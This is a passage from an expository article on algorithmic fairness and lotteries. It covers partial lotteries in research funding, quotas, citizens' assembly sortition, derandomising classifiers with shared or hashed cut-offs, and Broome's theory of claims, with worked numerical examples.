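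Bairaktari and colleagues solve this by grouping scores into narrow bands and keeping a random selection of applicants from each band waiting until the end. With 100 places and bands 0.01 wide, at most about 300 people are waiting at any time, however many apply. The gap between two people's chances exceeds the permitted limit by at most one percentage point.

### Lotteries for research money

The best-known use of such draws is in research funding. In a *partial lottery*, a funder accepts the strongest proposals, rejects the weakest and decides the rest by chance. Goldberg and colleagues list funders that use one, including the Health Research Council of New Zealand, the Swiss National Science Foundation, the Volkswagen Foundation, the British Academy, the Austrian Science Fund and the Swedish research council Formas. Several of these funders wanted to save reviewers' time. The UK government's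 Metascience Unit also argued in 2025 that panels spend less time separating near-identical proposals if they can leave the choice to chance.

The evidence on results is thinner. Goldberg and colleagues cite a British Academy announcement from April 2025 that it was extending its trial after the diversity of applicants and award holders had increased. The draw itself cannot have made the applicants more diverse, because it happens after people apply, though the prospect of a draw may have encouraged them. Goldberg and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Finn Luebber and colleagues, in which a lottery in a German funding line was associated with more female representation and a lower estimated economic cost. That lottery took place before peer review, unlike one that settles close calls after the reviews are in. Neither finding shows whether a lottery picks better research.

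The usual design has three tiers, and everyone in the middle tier has the same chance. This brings back the jumps in probability that the Lipschitz condition forbids. In an example by Goldberg and colleagues, eight proposals compete for two awards. The best proposal wins outright, and the next two each have a 50% chance of the other award. One reviewer then raises the fourth-best proposal's score by a point, which moves it into the middle tier. Its chance jumps from zero to a third, and the chances of the other two fall from 50% to a third.

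To measure such jumps, Goldberg and colleagues searched three sets of real reviews for the one-point change to a single review that did most damage. Two of the sets came from the machine learning conferences ICLR (2025) and NeurIPS (2024), where they simulated choosing which accepted papers to present as talks. The third covered 353 proposals to the Swiss National Science Foundation. They tested the Swiss foundation's own rule and MERIT, a method that the same researchers had proposed in 2025. Both start from a range of plausible quality for each proposal instead of a single score. The table shows the largest change in any proposal's chance when the funder selects 10%:

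| Reviews | MERIT | Swiss rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICLR | 31 points | 53 points |
| NeurIPS | 32 points | 63 points |
| Swiss foundation | 47 points | 92 points |

These are worst cases, and most one-point changes would have much less effect. The worst cases also vary erratically. When the selection rate rises to a third, MERIT's largest change falls to 0.1 points on the ICLR reviews but rises to 85 points on the NeurIPS reviews. Still, a rule does little to remove arbitrariness at the funding line if one reviewer's change of mind can move a proposal from near-certain failure to near-certain success.

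Goldberg and colleagues propose the Clipped Linear Lottery for funders and judge it by its *smoothness*. A lottery is smooth if, when one review changes, the sizes of the resulting changes in all the candidates' chances add up to at most L times the change in the review. Smoothness compares the same candidates before and after a change in the reviews, whereas individual fairness compares different candidates under the same reviews. A rule that always funds the first ten names on a list is smooth, because the reviews don't affect it, but unfair, because it can treat similar candidates differently. A rule can also treat similar candidates alike under every set of reviews and still change their chances abruptly when a score moves slightly.

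The Clipped Linear Lottery is provably smooth if its slope is low enough, and its worst-case loss of quality is provably close to the smallest possible. At a selection rate of 10%, no equally smooth rule can cut that loss by more than a tenth, unless the funder demands extreme smoothness. On all three sets of reviews, the lottery was much smoother than the existing designs at the same loss of quality.

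Smoother chances, however, distinguish less between strong and weak proposals. A funder might ask that chances be as steady as the average review score, which requires a slope of a half. With five reviews on the Swiss scale from 1 to 6, a one-point change in one review could then move a proposal's own chance by at most two percentage points. But a proposal with top marks could have a chance at most 50 percentage points higher than one with the lowest marks.

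A funder may also want to guarantee that no clearly worse proposal wins while a clearly better one loses. This can conflict with smoothness. If the funder treats every difference in score as clear, it has to fund the top proposals with certainty, and a tiny change in score can then drop the lowest-scoring winner below the cutoff. The funder can meet both aims only if "clearly better" means a large enough gap in score. With a slope of 2, the gap must exceed half the scale, because then either the higher-scoring proposal is certain to win or the lower-scoring one is certain to lose.

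### Quotas in every draw

Fixing the number of places for each group changes applicants' chances as well as the draw. Suppose that the vendor must give two places to S and two to T. The scores in S add up to 1.5, so each chance has to rise by 0.125, and the scores in T add up to 2.5, so each chance has to fall by 0.125. The chances in each group are then 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, the same as when parity was achieved by averaging the chances of applicants with equal rank. The two applicants with a score of 0.5 are therefore again 25 percentage points apart.

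The quota can force much larger gaps. Dwork and Ilvento describe a small group and another five times as large, with the same spread of ability. If the groups have 10 and 50 members, and 10 of the 20 places must go to the small group, everyone in the small group gets a place, while the average chance in the large group is 20%. At least one person in the large group therefore has a chance of 20% or less, while an equally able person in the small group is certain of a place.

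Drawing the winners is easy when the groups don't overlap. If the vendor lists S before T, the chances in each group add up to exactly 2, so systematic sampling gives each group two places every time. With a random number of 0.3, the method picks the second and fourth applicants in each group, whose chances are 0.25 and 0.75 in S and 0.5 and 1 in T. Using a single random number always picks the same ranks from both groups. Using a separate number for each group removes this link without changing anyone's chances.

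Within a quota, a lottery can also spread the burden more evenly than any fixed choice. García-Soriano and Bonchi (2021), in *Maxmin-Fair Ranking*, rank four men and four women, with men in first, second, fourth and fifth place on merit. From the top three onwards, each gender must make up at least half of every leading group, rounded down. The best single ranking moves the man in fourth place down one position and the man in fifth place down two, while the other two men lose nothing. A lottery over four rankings, all of which meet the quota, can instead make each of the four men lose 0.75 positions on average. (One of the four rankings, as printed, has its last two names the wrong way round, which would cost the man in fifth place 1.25 positions.)

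García-Soriano and Bonchi look for a *maxmin-fair* lottery over valid rankings, one that does as much as possible for the person who loses most, then for the next, and so on. There are far too many valid rankings to list, but their method needs only a few. It repeatedly puts more weight on the people who are doing worst, finds the best valid ranking for those weights and adds it to the lottery. Members of the same group stay in order of merit on average.

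One test of the lottery used the results of an Indian engineering entrance exam, taking the top 1,000 men and the top 1,000 women. Only four women were in the first hundred. When women had to make up about 30% of the top group at every cutoff, the best single ranking moved somebody down 358 places. With the lottery, nobody's average loss was more than about 186 places, and a standard measure of ranking quality fell by less than 1%. A particular draw can still push someone down much further than their average. People's actual average losses approach these figures if the same list is drawn many times, as when a recruitment site answers repeated searches. In a single round of university admissions, each applicant gets the result of only one draw.

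### Citizens' assemblies

Citizens' assemblies combine quotas and chance on a larger scale. An organiser invites a large random sample of the public to discuss a question such as climate policy, and an algorithm picks a panel from the volunteers to meet quotas the organiser has set for traits such as age, sex, education and region. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) describes quota-based selection as the predominant practice. Every volunteer has an equal claim to a seat, so under the Lipschitz condition they are all at distance 0 and should have the same chance of selection. But some kinds of people volunteer more than others, and *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) explains that correcting for this makes exactly equal chances impossible. Organisers instead make the chances as equal as the quotas allow.

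Here the quotas overlap, because everyone has an age, a sex and a region, so no single ordering of the list satisfies them all. No known method is always fast at finding even one valid panel. The software now in wide use solves the problem with *column generation*, which builds a lottery from a fairly small number of valid panels. One version, Leximin, makes the lowest chance of selection in the pool as high as possible.

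De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) point out in *Maximally Random Sortition* that many different lotteries over panels give people the same odds, and that details of the software determine which one an organiser gets. Some pairs of volunteers may then almost always serve together, or never. Their method, MaxEntropy, makes every valid panel equally likely. It gives the same probabilities as picking names at random, checking the quotas and starting again until a panel passes, but it works much faster. For the eight applicants, if we ignore scores and require two from each group, there are 36 valid panels and each applicant has a one-half chance of being selected.

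In real pools the chances are less even. De Azevedo and Gölz tested MaxEntropy on 86 past selections, and it produced a panel within the time limit for 78 of them. On the 47 selections that every method could handle, the least likely volunteer's chance of being picked averaged 3.4% under MaxEntropy and 8% under Leximin. A second method, FairMaxEntropy, is designed to match a chosen set of chances and otherwise be as random as possible. When set to match Leximin's chances, it produced panels with about 10% more distinct combinations of traits than Leximin's own, though it didn't always have time to match those chances exactly.

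The difference also showed up when they removed one quota, such as age, and checked how often a panel still met it by chance. For a fair number of traits, the column-generation lotteries never met the removed quota, because none of the panels they could draw did. Two lotteries that give individuals nearly the same odds can therefore treat a group very differently when no quota protects it.

Practical limits on the draw can also make one person's selection depend on another's. In some countries, organisers of citizens' assemblies can contact residents of only a limited number of cities. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (Gölz, Maly and colleagues, 2025) designs draws that respect this limit and still give every resident the same chance before the cities are chosen. After that, people who live elsewhere have no chance of selection.

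The organiser can make the final draw in public, for example by sampling a list of valid panels in advance, publishing it and picking one with a lottery machine. De Azevedo and Gölz calculate that, with 1,000 volunteers and a list of 10,000 panels, everyone's chance on the published list will almost certainly be within 2.5 percentage points of what the method intended. This guarantee is loose for someone whose intended chance is 3%, because it allows an actual chance anywhere from 0.5% to 5.5%.

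### More than one try

A student applies to several colleges, and what matters most is whether at least one accepts them. Dwork and Ilvento ask whether the whole system treats similar students similarly if each college does, and they show that it may not. Suppose two students are at distance 0.25, and every college accepts one with a chance of 0.5 and the other with a chance of 0.25. If the colleges draw independently, these are the chances of at least one acceptance:

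| Applications | Stronger student | Weaker student | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.4375 | 0.3125 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.578 | 0.297 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.684 | 0.254 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.763 | 0.206 |

The system breaks the condition for two, three or four applications and satisfies it again from the fifth, because both students are by then likely to get in somewhere. If p and q are the two chances at one college, the gap after two applications is

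(1 − (1 − p)²) − (1 − (1 − q)²) = (p − q)(2 − p − q).

Suppose two people have chances p and q of acceptance on each independent try. A second try widens the gap between their chances of being accepted at least once if p and q add up to less than 1, and narrows it if they add up to more than 1. Dwork and Ilvento prove that further tries preserve fairness if everyone already has at least a 50% chance of an acceptance and each new college gives everyone at least 50%. Selective colleges, and lenders who turn most people down, don't meet that requirement.

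If each of two colleges halves all the distances it works with, the combined result will satisfy the original condition, because the factor 2 − p − q in the formula is never more than 2. However, the chances of acceptance at each college will then vary less between applicants. The colleges can do better if they agree on the chances they use. To give the eight applicants overall chances equal to their scores, each college would accept those with scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 with chances of about 0.13, 0.29 and 0.5. This works only if everybody applies to both colleges.

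That condition often fails in practice, because applications take time and money. If two equally qualified students each have a 25% chance at every college, and one applies once and the other twice, their chances of getting in somewhere are 25% and 44%. No fairness rule within a single college can correct this. A single decision-maker who faces the same person repeatedly can fix the problem more easily by keeping the result of the first draw, so that reloading a bank's web page doesn't give a customer another chance at the better card.

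When people have to pass every stage, the effect is the opposite. If two people have chances of 0.75 and 0.5 at each of two independent stages, they pass both with chances of 0.5625 and 0.25, so a gap of 0.25 grows to 0.3125. The stages may also use different measures of similarity. In one of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, a university admits ten equally qualified students and its aid office offers each full funding with the same probability. Both offices treat all ten alike, but two students can pay for themselves and will attend whatever happens, while three need full support and can attend only if they win the draw.

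Classifiers that are each fair on their own can produce unfair results when they compete for the same person's attention. Suppose an employer and a seller of household goods compete for a single advertising slot, and the seller always outbids the employer. The employer bids for two equally qualified people with a chance of 50% each. The seller, whose own measure of similarity puts the two far apart, bids for the first 80% of the time and for the second 20% of the time. The first person then sees the job advertisement with a chance of 10% and the second with a chance of 40%. Dwork and Ilvento prove that such cases exist for any way of settling competing bids, unless the measures of similarity are all-or-nothing. They recommend choosing an advertiser at random before anyone bids, then running only that advertiser's classifier. If each advertiser is chosen half the time, both people see the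 job advertisement with a chance of 25%. However, the slot sometimes stays empty because the chosen advertiser doesn't bid, even when the other would have.

An institution that repeats its own draw can plan all the draws together. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) does this for assemblies that convene one panel after another. It requires everyone's chance of serving at some point to equal the total number of seats divided by the population, which is possible only if nobody serves twice. With three panels of 50 drawn from 3,000 people, that chance is 5%, and anyone not chosen in the first draw has a slightly better chance in the second.

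## Can the chance be removed afterwards?

*Derandomisation* replaces a randomised classifier with a deterministic one that behaves much like it. The data owner still uses chance, but only once, to pick the deterministic classifier. After that, the same record always gets the same answer.

### Why an operator may want a fixed rule

Repeated tries can defeat a random rule. *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan, 2019) gives the example of a spam filter that catches a message 99% of the time. If the filter makes a fresh random draw for every copy, a spammer who sends 300 copies has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Random rules are also harder to debug, test and visualise, and they complicate the systems that run them. Some practitioners object on ethical grounds, since the same person may be accepted one day and rejected the next. Keeping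 each person's first result prevents such reversals only as long as the operator recognises the person.

The standard way to get a fixed rule is to round, accepting everyone whose chance is above one half. This works well if most chances are close to 0 or 1. But if everyone has a 51% chance, rounding accepts everybody, while the original rule would have rejected 49%. Rounding can also undo the fairness the chances were meant to provide. The fair chances for the eight applicants, from the lowest score to the highest, are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1. Only applicants who scored 0.5 or more have a chance above one half, so rounding brings back the vendor's original cut-off.

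Three better methods all have the same form:

accept x if f(x) ≥ c(x),

where f(x) is x's chance under the randomised classifier and c(x) is a cut-off between 0 and 1. Each person's cut-off is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. Before the data owner draws the cut-offs, x's chance of acceptance is therefore still f(x), and people's odds still satisfy the Lipschitz condition. The methods differ in who shares a cut-off with whom.

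Whether two similar people share a random draw affects how often they get different results. If their chances of a positive result are p and q, with q larger, any method that preserves those chances gives them different results with probability at least q − p. Wu and colleagues require the probability of different results to be at most α · d(x, y) + β. Separate coin tosses can satisfy the Lipschitz condition and still fail this stronger test.

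### A cut-off for each person

Cotter and colleagues compute c(x) from x's record with a *hash function*, a fixed calculation that turns any input into a random-looking number. The data owner picks the function at random from a family in which one person's number gives no information about another's. In practice, each record then has its own fixed cut-off.

This method reproduces overall rates well, because high and low cut-offs average out over many people. Suppose the data owner wants to preserve m different rates, such as each group's acceptance rate, and N equally common records go into each of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rate under the fixed classifier is then within about

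½ √(m / (δN))

of the rate under the randomised one. For ten rates and 95% confidence, that is 7 percentage points with 10,000 records and 0.7 points with a million.

The averaging fails when many people have the same record, because they all get the same cut-off. Cotter and colleagues prove that this limits every fixed classifier. If a share s of a group has one record and a chance f of acceptance, a fixed classifier must get some rate for that group wrong by at least s times the smaller of f and 1 − f. In Agarwal and Deshpande's example, everyone in group A has the same record and a 50% chance, so any fixed classifier gets A's acceptance rate wrong by 50 points. The data owner could hash application numbers instead of records, but would then give different answers to people with identical records.

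*Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) also relies on the data being spread out. It converts randomised classifiers into fixed ones with the same guarantee on overall error, for three types of data, including data that follow a multidimensional bell curve. The guarantee does not cover whether similar people are treated similarly.

Using a separate cut-off for each person often gives similar people different results. Two people with chances p and q get different results with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), as if each had tossed a separate coin. If both chances are 0.5, this probability is one half, however alike the two people are. Wu and colleagues prove that for any distance measure and any number of people, there is a population and a fair randomised classifier for which this method gives every pair different results nearly half the time, almost regardless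 of how similar they are.

The method doesn't stop a determined spammer either. Adding one space to a message makes it a new record with a new cut-off, so sending slightly different copies works as well as sending identical copies did before.

Cotter and colleagues therefore suggest sorting similar records into clusters and giving each cluster one cut-off. Fewer clusters mean more consistent treatment but less accurate rates. Two nearly identical people on opposite sides of a cluster boundary still have unrelated cut-offs.

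### One cut-off for everybody

The data owner can draw a single number r uniformly between 0 and 1 and accept everyone whose chance of acceptance is at least r. Two people with chances p and q, where p ≤ q, get different results only if r falls between p and q, which happens with probability q − p. No method that keeps each person's chance the same can make different results less likely, so a shared cut-off preserves individual fairness exactly, with the same α and β as the randomised classifier.

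The eight applicants have four possible outcomes, each with probability one quarter:

| Where r falls | Applicants accepted | Vendor's mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.25 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 3 | 2 |

The average is still 5.75 acceptances and 1.75 mistakes. The two applicants with a score of 0.25 each have a 50% chance of acceptance, and they always get the same result. With separate tosses, they would get different results half the time.

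The disadvantage of a shared cut-off is that the overall acceptance rate varies more, because one draw affects everyone at once. If 10,000 people each have a 50% chance, separate cut-offs accept about 5,000, give or take 50. A shared cut-off accepts all of them or none, however many people there are.

The random threshold of Zuo and Khalili is closely related. Their prediction procedure draws a new threshold for every person, but using a single draw for everybody would leave each person's odds unchanged. It would also better fit their model, in which applicants know the threshold before deciding how much effort to make.

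### One cut-off for each neighbourhood

Wu and colleagues look for a compromise, in which similar people usually share a cut-off and dissimilar people usually don't. They use *locality-sensitive hashing*, which sorts people into buckets at random so that

probability that x and y land in different buckets = d(x, y).

On the test marked from 0 to 100, each point of difference counts as a distance of 0.2, up to a maximum of 1. The data owner can divide the scale into buckets five points wide, starting from a random position. Two people one point apart then fall into different buckets a fifth of the time, and people five or more points apart always do. Unlike fixed clusters, these buckets have boundaries that nobody can know in advance.

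An ordinary hash function then gives each bucket its own cut-off. The chance that two people get different results follows in two steps:

1. With probability 1 − d, they share a bucket and a cut-off. They then get different results with probability q − p.
2. With probability d, they have separate cut-offs. They then get different results with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

These add up to (q − p) + 2p(1 − q)d. The second term comes from using more than one cut-off. Since p is at most q, this term can't exceed d/2, so a classifier with a limit of α · d now has a limit of (α + ½) · d, plus a small rounding error.

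For the eight applicants, the data owner would pick a random point on the score scale and give the people on each side of it their own cut-off. The table compares the methods:

| | A cut-off for each person | For each neighbourhood | For everybody |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two applicants with 0.25 get different results | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| An applicant with 0.25 and one with 0.5 get different results | 50% | 31% | 25% |
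| Standard deviation of the number accepted | 1.03 | 1.79 | 1.92 |

The compromise barely reduces the variation in the number of acceptances here, because a single scale from 0 to 1 always splits into two buckets. It works better when many people are at distance 1 from one another, as on the test, so that there are many buckets and none holds a large share of the population.

Wu and colleagues also bound the share of similar pairs that one fixed classifier treats differently. In their example, the original classifier satisfies the Lipschitz condition, and there are 500 possible cut-offs. On average, at most 7.9% of the pairs within distance 1/20 get different results. They conclude that, with probability at least 3/4, at least 76% of such pairs get the same result.

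That probability is slightly too high if each pair consists of two different people. Suppose that five people stand 0.05 apart on a line, with chances of 0.4, 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6. At least one of the four neighbouring pairs gets different results 27.6% of the time, and then at most 75% of the pairs agree. A probability of 2/3 is safe, because the share of pairs with different results can exceed three times its average at most a third of the time.

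The method is applied as a separate step after training, and the data owner doesn't need to know how the classifier was trained. It can measure similarity on different features from those that predict the outcome. But not every distance measure has a locality-sensitive hash. Standard ones, such as straight-line distance, do, and approximations exist for some others. A metric that a regulator assembles from expert judgements might not have one.

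### Does group parity survive?

Wu and colleagues leave group fairness to future work, but the example of the eight applicants shows how the choice of cut-offs can affect it. Under the adjusted metric, the members of S and T have the same four chances of acceptance, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1. With a shared cut-off, both groups have the same number of acceptances, whatever r is. With independent cut-offs, the numbers match only 41% of the time.

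Fair affirmative action gives the groups the same average chance of acceptance but spreads the chances differently within each group. With a shared cut-off, the groups' acceptance rates match 74% of the time, differ by 25 points 23% of the time, and differ by 50 points 3% of the time. The average gap of 7.3 points equals the earthmover distance between the two groups' distributions of chances, by the same reasoning that Miroshnikov and colleagues applied to scores. A shared cut-off therefore guarantees parity in every draw only if the groups' whole distributions match.

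The comparison depends on population size. If each group had 10,000 members with the same mix of chances, separate cut-offs would typically leave a gap of about half a point, while the shared cut-off would still leave an average gap of 7.3 points under fair affirmative action. A data owner who wants a fixed rule with both parity and similar treatment does best to equalise the groups' distributions of chances first.

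Cotter and colleagues tested derandomisation on six datasets. They trained random mixtures of three to five fixed classifiers so that a protected group's true positive rate would match the whole population's at four different false positive rates. They then measured how much the gap between the two changed when they replaced the mixture with one fixed classifier. The table shows the largest change on test data, in percentage points:

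| Dataset | Rounding at one half | A cut-off for each record | Variable binning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communities and crime | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| COMPAS | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Law school | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| Adult | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Wikipedia comments | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Business listings | 1 | 2 | 1 |

*Variable binning*, their method for mixtures, divides people into clusters, lines up the people in each, and assigns each classifier a stretch of the line in proportion to its probability in the mixture. Similar people therefore usually get the same classifier. The method matched the mixtures well here but did much worse on a second task, in which the models predicted numbers and the group's distribution of predictions had to match the population's. On the Wikipedia comments it changed the gap by 18 points, compared with 1 point for record-by-record hashing.

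Newer methods avoid the problem by training the fixed classifier directly. Zhang and colleagues train with weights that penalise unfairness between groups, adjust the weights in each round, and average the resulting classifiers into a random mixture. To get a single classifier, they set the weights to their averages and train once more. They accept that this may reduce accuracy somewhat or violate parity slightly.

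Guarantees for a random mixture apply to its average performance, so an operator also needs to know how well the fixed classifier chosen to replace it works on new people. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) relates the mixture's average overall error to that of the fixed classifier. Suppose a mixture is wrong 15% of the time on average, 60% of the time on cases the fixed classifier gets wrong and 10% of the time on cases it gets right. If the fixed classifier's error rate is e, then 0.6e + 0.1(1 − e) = 0.15, so e is 10%.

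### Why the impossibility remains

Whichever of these methods is used, a fair deterministic classifier must still treat everyone in a connected population alike. A shared cut-off can produce four classifiers for the eight applicants, and only the one that accepts everybody satisfies the Lipschitz condition. Each of the other three accepts one person and rejects another whose score is only 0.25 lower. The data owner therefore gets an unfair classifier three times out of four, even though the draw is fair.

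Even the draw can't be perfectly fair if it chooses from a finite list, as Wu and colleagues found for populations with no gaps. Their Proposition 2.4 proves it in three steps:

1. Suppose the list has n classifiers, each equally likely, and at least one of them accepts some people and rejects others.
2. Somewhere between a person it accepts and a person it rejects, that classifier's answer must jump. There are therefore two people, as close together as we like, who get different answers from it.
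3. The data owner draws that classifier with probability 1/n, so the two people get different results at least that often. Since their distance can be arbitrarily small, no multiple α of it can cover this probability, and β must be at least 1/n.

In practice this violation can be tiny. Twenty random bits are enough to choose among about a million shared cut-offs, which adds about one in a million to β. Drawing from a continuous range of cut-offs would avoid the violation, but no computer can do that exactly. The violation is much larger after the draw, when a single classifier is in place and β would have to be 1.

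How long the classifier stays in place therefore matters. If the vendor drew a new shared cut-off every year for ten years, an applicant with a 50% chance who applied each year would expect five acceptances. With a single draw, the same applicant would get ten or none. The odds before the first draw are the same in both cases, but a single draw leaves the applicant no later chance to recover from a bad result. Redrawing on a fixed schedule limits how long a bad draw lasts, and still stops people from gaining by reapplying between draws.

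Nobody can tell from a finished classifier whether it was drawn at random or chosen. One of the four possible results for the eight applicants is the vendor's original cut-off at 0.5, which makes no mistakes. A vendor who could redraw in private would get it after four attempts on average and could then present it as the result of a fair lottery. The data owner therefore has to publish the odds beforehand and make the draw in a way others can check.

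## Is a lottery fair to the person who loses?

An applicant who loses an honest draw can still object that somebody with an identical record won. The Lipschitz condition doesn't resolve this objection, because it constrains people's chances before the draw (*ex ante*) and not their outcomes after it (*ex post*). Two people with the same 50% chance can get opposite results.

A shared cut-off prevents anyone from ending up worse off than an equal, as long as the vendor can accept any number of people. It cannot help when the good is scarce. If two patients need the same kidney equally, either one gets it and the other is worse off than an equal, or neither gets it.

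### Broome's theory of claims

The philosopher John Broome defended lotteries for such cases in papers of 1984 and 1990, and *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) applies his theory to algorithms. The theory centres on *claims*. A person has a claim to a good when fairness is a reason to give it to them, for example because they need it or have earned it. A utilitarian gives the kidney to whichever patient benefits most and has nothing more to say about the other. Broome thinks the other patient still had a claim, and that simply overriding it was unfair.

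For Broome, fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. It depends on how people fare relative to one another, so people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly if they all get the same amount, "or indeed none at all", as *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, destroying it would be perfectly fair to both, though terrible. Broome regards a chance of getting the kidney as a "surrogate satisfaction" of a claim, the next best thing to the kidney itself. On this theory, a lottery saves a life and treats the loser less unfairly than picking the winner outright would, but the result is still unfair.

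Jain and colleagues turn the theory into two conditions. People with stronger claims must have better chances, and everyone with some claim must have some chance. The Lipschitz condition requires neither, since it allows a rule that gives everybody the same odds and a rule that gives applicants with weak claims no chance.

Suppose the vendor has two places for the eight applicants and treats their scores as the strength of their claims. Jain and colleagues' weighted lottery draws one winner at a time, and in each round the chances of the remaining applicants are proportional to their claims. Their partial lottery can instead give one place to the strongest applicant and draw the other between the next two. The table compares both with the Clipped Linear Lottery at a slope of 1:

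| Score | Applicants | Weighted lottery | Partial lottery | Clipped Linear Lottery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Winners' total score, on average | | 1.35 | 1.75 | 1.575 |

Only the weighted lottery meets both of Broome's conditions, but it selects the weakest winners. The partial lottery does as well as taking the top two, but it breaks the Lipschitz condition, because applicants whose scores are 0.25 apart have chances that differ by 0.5. The weighted lottery can break it too. With seven places, it would accept all seven applicants who have any claim and reject the one with a score of 0, only 0.25 below the next.

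### When everyone refuses the same person

A second argument for chance concerns people who apply to many places. One employer's odd criteria do an applicant little harm unless every other employer adopts them too. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, attribute this argument to Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. Jain and colleagues report that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 companies use the same supplier of automated hiring tools, HireVue. If its software underrates someone, many employers may turn that person away for the same reason.

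Four employers each have 25 interviews to offer to the same 100 equally good applicants. If all four use the same ranking, 25 people get four interviews each and 75 get none. If each employer holds its own draw, the chance of getting no interview is 0.75⁴, so about 32 people get none, even though the total number of interviews is the same.

This works only if the draws are independent. If all four employers bought software that gave each record one permanent cut-off, as some derandomised classifiers do, the same 75 people would lose at all four. Employers could also spread the interviews more widely without a lottery if they each used different sensible criteria. A lottery is useful when they all buy the same software or train on the same data.

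Jain and colleagues simulated the effect with decision-makers who each accept a quarter of the applicants and measure claims with a little error. With more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery that lowered each decision-maker's expected benefit by 2% cut the share of people whom everyone refused by over 20%. They describe a similar harm over time, when success in one round strengthens a person's claim in the next. For example, good health care early in life may increase a person's life expectancy, which later helps them qualify for a scarce treatment. In their model, if the benefit of an early win is large enough, lotteries reduce the share of people who are always refused.

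Human decision-makers disagree with one another and with their own earlier decisions, but Jain and colleagues argue that this inconsistency is no substitute for a lottery because it does not follow the strength of people's claims. Prejudice can concentrate the bad outcomes on the same groups.

### Is a draw more arbitrary than a cut-off?

The most common objection to a lottery is that it is arbitrary. Defenders answer that a sharp cut-off on a noisy score is also arbitrary. In the New Adult Census data, 95% of people share their recorded features with people in both the high-income and the low-income class, so no rule based on those features can get all of them right. Equally accurate models also disagree about some people, whose predictions then depend on which model someone happened to choose. Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*. Meyer and colleagues cite estimates that it affects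 44% of the defendants tested in the COMPAS data when the models are linear and 69.4% when they are decision trees.

Suppose that each score on the 0 to 100 test contains a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If one applicant scores 61 and another 60, and we know nothing else about them, there is a 56% chance that the first is really better. If the scores are 80 and 60, the chance is 99.8%. The objection that a cut-off is arbitrary therefore carries weight for the first pair but almost none for the second.

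Even for the first pair, choosing the higher scorer is right 56% of the time and tossing a coin is right 50% of the time, so noise alone does not favour the coin. Noise means only that using the coin loses little accuracy. The case for using it has to rest on something else, such as Broome's theory of claims or the harm of repeated exclusion.

Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, uses Broome's account to argue that fixed cut-offs are sometimes unfair and that a lottery would be fairer, especially where the criteria are arbitrary and many institutions apply the same ones. Vredenburgh also answers the objection that lotteries are morally no better than other arbitrary methods. Unlike a fresh draw with equal odds, a rule such as alphabetical order favours the same people every time it is used.

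Another objection accepts lotteries only between people with equal claims. Broome argues that if two patients with exactly equal claims must have equal chances, it is implausible that one should lose every chance when their claim becomes slightly weaker. Jain and colleagues illustrate this with two patients whose chances of surviving with a new kidney are 51% and 49%. But the philosopher Brad Hooker points out that it would be very unfair if a much weaker claimant won. Jain and colleagues give the example of two patients with 99% and 1% chances of survival.

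If each patient's chance of the kidney is proportional to their chance of survival, the lottery lowers expected survival by the same amount in both cases, from 51% to 50.02% for the first pair and from 99% to 98.02% for the second. Hooker's case seems worse because, when the weaker patient wins, the kidney goes to someone who will almost certainly die anyway, though this happens only 1% of the time. The average loss is much larger for pairs in between. With survival chances of 75% and 25%, the lottery lowers expected survival from 75% to 62.5%.

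Jain and colleagues respond with the partial lottery, which accepts very strong claims, rejects very weak ones and draws lots among the rest. But someone must decide where the draw begins and ends, and a person just outside it can make the same complaint as a person just below a cut-off. Raising the chance of selection gradually with the strength of the claim until it reaches certainty, as in the Clipped Linear Lottery, avoids this problem.

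All these proposals assume that someone can measure the strength of claims. James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood objected in 2015 that Broome's theory depends on weights that nobody can calculate. Sharadin replies that this does not undermine Broome's account of what fairness requires, and Jain and colleagues add that utilitarian and rights-based methods also involve putting numbers on things that are hard to measure. Both replies seem right, but neither helps a hospital much in choosing the weights.

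### What the loser can learn from the result

A rejected applicant usually wants a reason. Spiekermann argues in *Good Reasons for Losers* that equal chances beforehand are not enough, and that we must also be able to tell the loser truthfully that the result could easily have gone the other way. A draw made after people apply can meet this test, but a cut-off generally can't, because the loser would have needed a different record to win.

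That is a reason to accept the result, but it doesn't tell the loser how to do better next time. US credit law requires lenders to justify a refusal, and Meyer and colleagues note that this is difficult when an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. A lender that used a lottery could explain what lowered the applicant's chance to, say, 45%, and then report that the draw went against them. The explanation is useful to the applicant, but the report of the draw, though honest, may sound like an evasion.

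The method of choosing who enters the draw can also provide a reason. In one of Jain and colleagues' designs, the data owner trains the same kind of model eleven times on different random halves of the data. People selected by all eleven models get a place automatically. Those selected by only some enter a draw, weighted by the number of models that selected them, so every winner was selected by at least one model. A loser might learn that four of eleven equally reasonable models would have selected them.

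### What a lottery costs in accuracy

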